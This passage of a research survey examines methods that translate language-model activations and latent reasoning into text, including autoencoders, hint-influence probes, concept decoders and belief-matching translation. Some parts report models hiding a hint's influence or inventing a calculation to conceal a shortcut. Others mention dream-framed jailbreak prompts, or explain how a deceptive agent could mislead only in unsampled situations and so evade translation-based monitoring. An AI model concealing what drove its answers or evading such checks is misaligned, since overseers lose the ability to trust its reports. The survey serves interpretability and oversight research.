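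The editing experiments do this, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. A different description that led the reconstructor to the same vector would have scored just as well.

Denamganaï proves a related result. Suppose the verbaliser always swapped "rewarded" and "penalised", and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person would read the opposite of what was meant. A high score cannot rule out such a consistent swap, though the warm start makes it unlikely.

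Chalnev's system shows that a translation can identify an activation without being accurate. Its reconstructor picked the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases using only the translation, although the translations routinely got names and objects wrong.

To measure the difference, Denamganaï wrote short, true accounts of about 95 conversations for each of two models, then made false rivals by changing one or two claims in each. A language model had to pick the true account using either the transcript or a translation of one activation near the end. Its score was an AUC. Since the accounts could give some clues away, Denamganaï also measured a floor by supplying evidence from another conversation:

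gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With translations from Qwen, the score was 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. The gain was about 25% for Gemma and 92–100% with the transcript. When the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, most methods that used Qwen's translations or activations had gains of 58–74%. The translations were good enough to identify which conversation an activation came from, but not to determine what had happened in it.

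One activation can't encode a whole conversation, and a linear probe also recovered little of what distinguished the true accounts from the false ones. Some information was therefore lost before the activation reached the verbaliser.

### Whether a hint changed the answer

Denamganaï's second experiment is closer to the earlier hint example. Two models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, and each prompt included a hint. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the option the model would have chosen anyway. A probe on the activation just before the answer distinguished these cases fairly well, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.87. None of the 1,095 translations of the activation at that position mentioned a hint.

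Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* found a similar gap with opinion surveys, where the pressure came from a stated opinion, a supposed majority or a pattern in earlier answers. A simple classifier could recover the model's answer from the wording of the translation with an AUC of at least 0.98, and could usually recover the direction of the pressure. Its AUC was only 0.58 to 0.60 for detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer. Probes on the same activations scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher. On a second dataset the classifier reached 0.83 to 0.92, but that set had only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have inflated the result.

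Reinforcement learning uses no labels that hide the hint, so such labels can't cause the omission here. A more likely cause is that mentioning the fact barely improves the reconstruction. On one dataset, Sood's probe reached 0.765 using a single number from the activation. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. If they all varied equally, getting one completely wrong would lower the FVE by about 0.0003. The verbaliser could raise the FVE far more by using the same words to describe the topic.

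Sood tested this explanation by adding a sentence to each translation that correctly stated whether the opinion had swayed the model. The reconstructor did no better with this sentence than with its negation. This result is consistent with the explanation, but the reconstructor had probably seen few such sentences, and one trained on them might learn to use them.

Bazzani and Mossing found that performance on their hint test improved only during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. None of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. The probe results make that unlikely to be the full explanation, at least for the models Denamganaï and Sood examined.

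### More layers, more context and a fact-checking reward

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a general introduction to the method, says that the translations become more informative as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing confirm this only for early training. Scores on all their tests rose sharply over the first 100 steps. By step 500 the reconstruction reward was still rising, but scores had fallen on two tests: recognising the historical period of a text, and naming a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had answered without writing any steps. The verbaliser had apparently replaced useful information with information that helped the reconstructor more.

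Their improved system gives the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. This helped on most tests. For the last 50 steps, they also added a reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which compared each claim with the preceding text and with continuations that the model might write. The share of true claims rose substantially. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by becoming vague.

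The judge's instructions limit what this can achieve. A claim about the model's inner state "can't be checked" by comparing it with text, so it doesn't affect the reward. The reward therefore favours accurate remarks about the input, which brings the method closer to text inversion. A variant that received activations from 12 consecutive positions went further, quoting runs of 11.2 tokens from the source on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard system.

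Dingeto proposes training the model under study instead of the translator. Small linear predictors, trained along with the model, keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial setting, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, a small real language model, they were correct 44–46% of the time. Like SIM-CoT, this method makes a state hold specified content but doesn't show that the model uses it.

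An auditor who receives a slightly modified model may not need to repeat the training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders carry over to lightly fine-tuned versions of a model with little loss in FVE.

### Continuous thoughts and loops

No published study appears to have used a natural language autoencoder on continuous thoughts or on the loops of a recurrent-depth model. The closest evidence comes from ordinary models that calculate without writing out their work. Chalnev took activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B just after expressions such as "4 * 7 =". For problems with two-digit answers, the translation never contained the right answer in 50 attempts, although a probe could read the answer's first digit perfectly.

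Latent reasoning would make the warm start more of a problem. In an ordinary document, Claude can at least read the text that led to an activation. For the third continuous thought in the watermelon problem, Claude could read only the question, and its guess about what the model was thinking would be a written solution. The verbaliser would therefore start from the same labels that reconstruction is meant to replace.

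Text inversion would also be easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent their verbaliser from copying the whole input by training on passages longer than the 500 tokens it can write. A school maths problem is several times shorter than that limit, so a verbaliser for Coconut could simply repeat the question. Because Coconut's latent steps involve no randomness, a sufficiently capable reconstructor could then compute the vector from the question. The FVE would be close to 1 even though the text contained none of the steps.

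Huginn's early loops retain some of the random starting noise, which no description of the reasoning could recover. Later loops may differ from one another by less than the 20–40% of variation that current systems lose. If so, a verbaliser could give nearly the same description for all of them and still match Anthropic's scores.

Designers could also give the reconstructor the question, so that repeating it in the translation would not improve the reconstruction. The reconstructor would then have to be too weak to redo the reasoning by itself, or it could rebuild the activation without using the translation.

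## Training on causal effects, future behaviour and a listener's beliefs

A fact that decides a model's answer may take up very little of an activation, so a translator rewarded for reconstruction can omit it and lose almost no reward. Researchers can instead reward a translator for getting the consequences of a state right. One way is to change something and record what happens to the answer. Another is to ask what the model will do next. The oldest proposal compares what a listener would believe after receiving the state with what the same listener would believe after reading a sentence.

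### Removing the hint and recording the answer

In the earlier hint example, the translator trained on labels taken from written reasoning learned to report the hint a quarter of the time. Labels recording that the prompt contained a hint could not show whether the model had relied on it. To test that, researchers can run the model with and without the hint and use the result as the label.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models on labels of this kind. They added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, with the letter chosen at random, and recorded whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed when they removed it. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict in words whether the answer would change and, if so, to which letter. The loss is the same as before, and the label is the outcome of the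 experiment.

The trained copy got both parts of the prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Qwen without this training. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers worded the hint so that about half of the answers would change. Training on these labels removes the reward for leaving the hint out, because denying its influence raises the loss whenever the hint affected the answer.

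But the trained copy received no activations in this test. It read the question and the hint as text, and because it started as a copy of the model, it could answer the question again without the hint and compare the two letters. A trained Llama-3.1-8B scored only 58.1% on the same task. Li and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computation, but Qwen may just be better than Llama at guessing which letter Qwen would choose.

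### Swapping an activation

A second experiment by Li and colleagues does involve an internal state. The model should complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". They took an activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of", inserted it into the Paris run at one token across a block of layers, and recorded whether the answer changed, for example to "Italy". The translator received the original sentence, the token position, the layers and the inserted vector, and had to predict the outcome.

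| Translator for Qwen3-8B | Removed hint | Swapped activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the inserted vector | – | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The translator in the second row never received the vector but did nearly as well as one that did, so the vector accounts for about four of the 64 percentage points. The gap was similar when Llama was the model under study (48.6% with the vector and 45.2% without it).

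The translator's other inputs reveal much about the correct output. About half of the swaps left the answer unchanged, and for those the translator needs only the original answer. The prompts also listed the possible answers, and in most layers of the Llama training data, every sampled swap at the option naming the new answer changed the output. A translator told that the swap was at the word "Italy" could therefore guess that the answer became "Italy". Li and colleagues had already balanced the data to weaken such cues, because otherwise the translator could have done well by learning at which positions swaps usually change the answer.

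A third task, describing which inputs activate a given feature, gives some grounds for optimism about imperfect labels. The labels were descriptions from an automated pipeline. When the researchers examined 100 translations that a judge had scored at zero, they attributed about 28% to the translator's own errors and about 44% to poor labels. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". Its label mentioned technical terms about algorithms, but the translator correctly described comparisons and contrasts. Training can evidently average out random label errors, but the omissions in written reasoning are systematic, so more data would teach the translator to repeat them.

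### Intervention labels for latent steps

For a latent reasoning model, an intervention label can distinguish two cases that have the same written solution. Suppose the model holds 84 in its second latent state while solving the watermelon problem. Researchers replace that state with one from a run that starts with 200 watermelons, where the corresponding number is 140. The answer should change from 21 to 35 if the model uses the state, but stay at 21 if the model recalled it as the answer to a stock problem. A translator that only copies the reference solution can't predict which will happen.

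The label still describes an effect without establishing what the state holds. An answer of 35 would fit a state that holds 140, but it would also fit one that holds the starting number, 200, from which the model recalculates the rest. A donor problem that starts with 280 and removes half could distinguish the two. The answer would be 35 if the state supplies the 140 that remain, and 49 if it supplies the 280. The researchers have to think of both possibilities before they can design this experiment.

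A bigger obstacle is that many latent states have little effect. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four systems that use latent tokens to reason about images: LanteRn, LVR, Monet and ILVR. In each system, at least one uninformative replacement for the latent tokens, such as zeros, left accuracy roughly the same. Some individual answers may have changed in ways that cancelled out, but if most stayed the same, a translator could do well by always predicting "no change".

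Where the states do affect the answer, their position can be enough to predict the label. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) intervened on individual steps in Coconut and CODI and found that influence is concentrated in some steps and travels along a few long-range routes. In the CODI model studied in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, replacing the last two latent vectors with random ones did not lower accuracy, while the third and fifth held the intermediate values. A translator trained on that model could learn which positions matter and ignore the vectors. To prevent this, researchers would need similar numbers of changed and unchanged answers at every latent position, and some positions may not provide enough of both.

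### Sixteen concepts that must predict behaviour

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train a translator to answer questions about what a model will do, and restrict how much information it receives. Their system has an encoder and a decoder. At each token, the encoder compares the activation of Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 learned directions, which they call concepts, and keeps only the 16 strongest matches:

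a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁ · a + b)

Here a is the activation, W₁, W₂ and b are learned, and TopK keeps the 16 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder starts as a copy of Llama. It receives a′ and a question and writes an answer. Since the encoder does not receive the question, it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions. An auditor can check whether any of the selected concepts supports the decoder's answer.

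The first stage of training uses web pages. Llama reads 32 tokens, the encoder passes on concepts from the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16. The labels are what the page's author wrote, which may differ from what Llama would have written. Training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions worked slightly worse.

The second stage is more closely tied to the model's behaviour. It uses conversations in which Llama has made an assumption about the user, such as their marital status. Llama answers several questions about each conversation, and the dataset includes only those where all the answers fit the assumption. The decoder was trained on 78 such attributes and tested on two others, gender and age. With enough training on web data, it matched a decoder that received the full activations.

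The best evidence that the decoder reads activations comes from a test with 58 planted concepts, such as oceans or denim. The researchers added a vector for one concept to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." and asked whether the assistant was thinking about anything specific. The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than Llama or a decoder trained without the 16-concept limit. The 16-concept decoder could not have got the concept from the text, and it had never trained on altered activations.

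The hint test is less convincing. Llama had to give the 9,950th to 9,999th prime numbers, and the prompt included a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually made up a calculation, while the decoders often revealed the hint. But the test had no cases where Llama received the hint and ignored it, so a decoder that reported every hint in the prompt would have scored equally well. One of the sampled answers repeats the phrase "top-secret shortcut". The same objection applies to a test on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. On prompts that disguised the request as a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action half the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. But the prompts named the action, so a decoder could have succeeded just by recovering their text.

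Huang and colleagues also used the concepts to check surprising answers. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to concern about legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a description mentioning legal or formal contexts. The description also mentions full stops and references to future events, and the researchers do not report how often the concept appears on harmless requests. They acknowledge that they could not easily test why the model refused.

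A second claim had better support. When Llama wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9, the decoder's output mentioned dates or times about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had already shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error. Most of the evidence comes from that intervention, and the decoder's output would have been a good reason to try it.

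Training a translator to predict behaviour avoids the circularity only if the behaviour is something other than the model's account of itself. If the translator predicts what a reasoning model will write next, the label is again written reasoning, as with the questions Bauer and colleagues used to train their oracles. If it predicts the model's answer, it can recover the problem and solve it itself. Predicting the mistaken answer of 22 in the invented run would require some information about that run, but a translator could learn to do this without mentioning the faulty subtraction that caused the mistake.

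Huang and colleagues suggest a harder task in which an agent receives a description of a behaviour and has to choose which neurons to disable to stop that behaviour. They argue that an assistant that succeeds at such tasks "has necessarily learned something true about the model's internal structure". This is plausible for an agent that has to find the right neurons itself. It doesn't hold for tasks that only require predicting an outcome, as Li and colleagues' results without the inserted vector show.

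### Why an oracle trained on answers names the answer

The oracle described in the iter.ca notes appears to be the only published attempt to train a translator for latent reasoning on signals like these. The developer trained it on a CODI model's latent steps to predict the final answer, the original prompt and the effect of removing a step. Its readings were mostly wrong, and it tended to name the final answer.

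The training tasks make this failure likely because none of them lowers the loss for an oracle that can tell 36 from 84. In the watermelon problem, an oracle trained on early answers would get the same label, "21", for the states holding 36, 84 and 63. It minimises its loss by giving the same output for all three, so training rewards it for ignoring the differences between steps. The removal task also depends on the final answer, since the oracle has to predict whether that answer will survive. Recovering the prompt requires only the numbers in the question, which were there before any reasoning.

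The answer also doesn't show which intermediate steps the model took. A model that passes through 36, 84 and 63 would have the same label as one that goes straight from 84 to 21. The oracle avoids repeating the omissions of a written solution only because its labels contain no steps.

The removal signal was probably weak in this type of model too. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* trained a similar CODI model that could also answer without latent steps. On GSM8K problems, it got 36.7% right without latent steps, 41.6% with them and 42.1% with written steps. On common-sense questions, the latent steps made no difference. Removing a single step would therefore often leave the answer unchanged. Latent steps helped more on the easier arithmetic problems in the MultiArith dataset, where they raised accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3%, so such problems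 would provide better training examples.

It is less clear whether the latent vectors already contain the final answer. When the researchers converted the vectors directly into tokens, they found the intermediate values but not the answer. A follow-up post, *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, reported finding the answer too. It used a tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction at each layer. Its main example is the problem in which a team of 3 recruits 5 members and then all 8 recruit 2 more each. The post takes the answer to be 10, but the correct answer is 24. Unless the model itself answered 10, the example shows only that the lens can produce a number that isn't one of the intermediate values. Even if no vector contained the answer, an oracle could get it by combining the intermediate values.

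*Cocoracle*, an earlier project by the same developer, syvb, took its labels from the written steps that latent thoughts had replaced. Its output shared about 34% of its tokens with the true steps, so it learned at least to write about steps. The developer has since proposed searching for ordinary text that leaves the model in the same internal state as a latent thought. This would define a translation by its effect on its reader, as a much older method does.

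### When a vector and a sentence mean the same thing

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies pairs of artificial agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross a junction without colliding. People played the same games using words. The paper treats a vector and a phrase as synonymous if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

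Let x be the speaker's situation, c what the listener can already see, and z a message, which may be a vector or a phrase. The listener's belief follows from Bayes' rule:

β(z, c) = p(x | z, c) ∝ p(z | x) p(x | c)

The belief depends on how often the speaker sends z in each situation. For a vector z and a candidate phrase z′, the mismatch is the average divergence between the two beliefs:

q(z, z′) = average over c of KL(β(z, c) ‖ β(z′, c))

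The method translates z as the phrase with the smallest q. It can only choose from a fixed list of words and phrases that people used, so it can't compose new sentences.

Andreas and colleagues illustrate the criterion with two small languages. One has a name for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The few-sided shape and the hexagon are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. A listener hears a description and has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". A listener who hears "hexagon" is certain of the shape. One who hears "many" gives the hexagon a 50% chance, so the divergence between the two beliefs is ln 2, or about 0.69. One who hears "few" gives the hexagon no chance, so the divergence is infinite. The method therefore translates "hexagon" as "many".

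A translator rewarded for the listener's success would choose "few", because only that word guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. The listener would then act correctly on a false belief. Similarly, a translator trained purely on whether a person reading its output predicts the model's answer, or on some other outcome, could lead that person to the right prediction through a false belief.

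Matching beliefs does put a limit on how much success the listener can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every translation has q of at most D, then

expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward with a shared language − √(2D)

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to limit the average distance between the two beliefs to √(D/2), where D is their divergence. A listener with the wrong belief can misjudge the reward of any action by at most that distance. It can make this error on both the best action and the action it chooses instead, so it loses at most √(2D) in reward. With D = 0.02, the limit is 0.2. In the shapes game, D is 0.69 and the limit is 1.18, which is more than the whole range of rewards and so doesn't rule out any possible loss.

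In the experiments, a simulated human listener read the translated message and guessed which of two situations the speaker was in. The simulation agreed with real people 77–83% of the time. The comparison method chose the phrase that people most often used in the situations where the agent sent the vector.

| Game | Human speaker, no translation | Matching beliefs | Most frequent phrase | Random phrase |
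|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming colours | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Describing birds | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Driving | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Matching beliefs worked nearly as well as a human speaker for birds and slightly better for colours. In the driving game, where the agents had more to communicate, it was only a little better than guessing.

### A rare sentence can be the right translation

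The comparison method in these games resembles ordinary training on labels, because both favour the text that most often accompanies a state. The researchers' slides, also titled *Translating Neuralese*, show why this can go wrong. A person in the driving game might say "not sure" in many situations, so that phrase could be the one most often paired with a vector that means something definite.

Matching beliefs would change the result of the earlier hint example, in which the model relied on the hint in half of the cases, mentioned it in a quarter of those, and never mentioned it otherwise. A state that reveals the reliance makes a listener certain of it. A sentence mentioning the hint does the same, because such sentences appear only when the model relied on it, so the divergence is zero. After text that doesn't mention the hint, the listener would put the chance of reliance at 43%, and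 the divergence is 0.85. The method would therefore choose the mention every time, whereas a translator trained on the labels would produce it a quarter of the time. The method would still choose the mention every time if the written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 1% of the cases where the model relied on it.

The improvement depends on knowing whether the model relied on the hint in each case, because researchers calculate these beliefs from how often a sentence appears when it did and when it didn't. They could find out by removing the hint, at least for a sample of questions. If the written reasoning never mentioned the hint, the list of phrases would contain no suitable translation. The list would also lack a translation for Claude's parallel pathways for addition if every explanation describes carrying the one.

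In the original method's games, x is what the speaker observes, supplied by a simulator, rather than anything about the speaker's reasoning. The closest equivalent for a latent reasoning model is the question. If a latent state still identifies the question, the phrase that produces the most similar belief is a restatement of the question, and the method performs text inversion. To translate a reasoning step, researchers would have to define x as a fact about the computation, such as whether the model computed 36 as an intermediate result, and then establish that fact by experiment.

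### Why belief matching assumes a cooperative speaker

The two players in these games share a reward and follow the same policy, so neither gains by misleading the other. The listener can work out what a message means from how the speaker normally uses it, but a speaker with other aims could exploit this to mislead the listener.

Suppose a car always sends another car a certain vector when the junction is clear, and researchers correctly translate it as "all clear". Later the first car starts sending the same vector while entering the junction, so that the other car won't compete for space. The translation still matches what the vector leads the other car to believe, but that belief is now false. A translator can therefore correctly report what a listener would conclude and still repeat a deception.

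If researchers observed the car while it was deceiving, they could correct the translation by including those situations in p(z | x), and the vector would no longer indicate a clear junction. But a model might mislead only in situations that nobody has sampled. The guarantee on rewards would not help either, because it concerns a reward that both players want to maximise.

A latent state also differs from a message because the model has no human listener. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the method could apply to any network in which one part encodes information for another. In a reasoning model, the later layers would then be the listener. Ordinary training gives the earlier and later layers a common goal of producing an output with low loss. This makes the earlier states useful to the later layers without making them informative to a person about why the model is pursuing that output.

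### Translation without paired text

*Translating Neuralese* needs people and agents to play the same games, though it does not need a human phrase for each vector. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) count these shared games as paired data and try to do without them in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. They use methods for translating between human languages when no bilingual texts exist.

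In their game, a sender agent looked at one photograph and sent six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and a receiver agent had to pick out that photograph from ten. The researchers collected the messages and a separate set of English photo captions, without matching captions to messages. They took a language model trained on English, continued its training on the messages, and then used back-translation, in which the system translates a sentence into the other language and learns to recover the original from the translation.

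They scored the translations by word overlap with human captions of the same image, using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. The scores ranged from 6.1 to 9.2, depending on how the other images in the game were chosen. Translations of messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so writing typical captions wasn't enough to get the higher scores. The same method scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, although it had fewer of those to learn from. The CLIP score, which compares a text directly with the image, was at most 0.19 for the translations, against 0.15 for untrained agents and 0.29 for human captions. The translations therefore closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained agents' CLIP score and that of human captions.

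Translations usually named the main subject of the image but sometimes added things that weren't there, such as a final "and a mouse" for a picture with no mouse. Levy and colleagues suggest that the system had learned how long captions usually are and added words to reach that length. They also found that scores on the same images were uncorrelated between languages from different training runs, so each run probably produced its own language. A translator for latent states may likewise need retraining for each new model.

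Without paired messages and captions, the system can't learn that a particular message goes with the wrong caption, but it still learns what English descriptions normally contain. For a latent reasoning model, the obvious English text would be a collection of written solutions, and the system would be trained to make its translations resemble them. If the model had skipped a step, the translator might add one to reach the usual length, as it did with the mouse. If the model used a method that no written solution describes, the translator would have no English examples of it. Levy and colleagues propose translating a message into English and back, then testing whether the receiver can still use it. For latent reasoning, researchers could put the back-translated state into the model and see whether it gives the same answer, but a state that the model ignores would pass with any translation.
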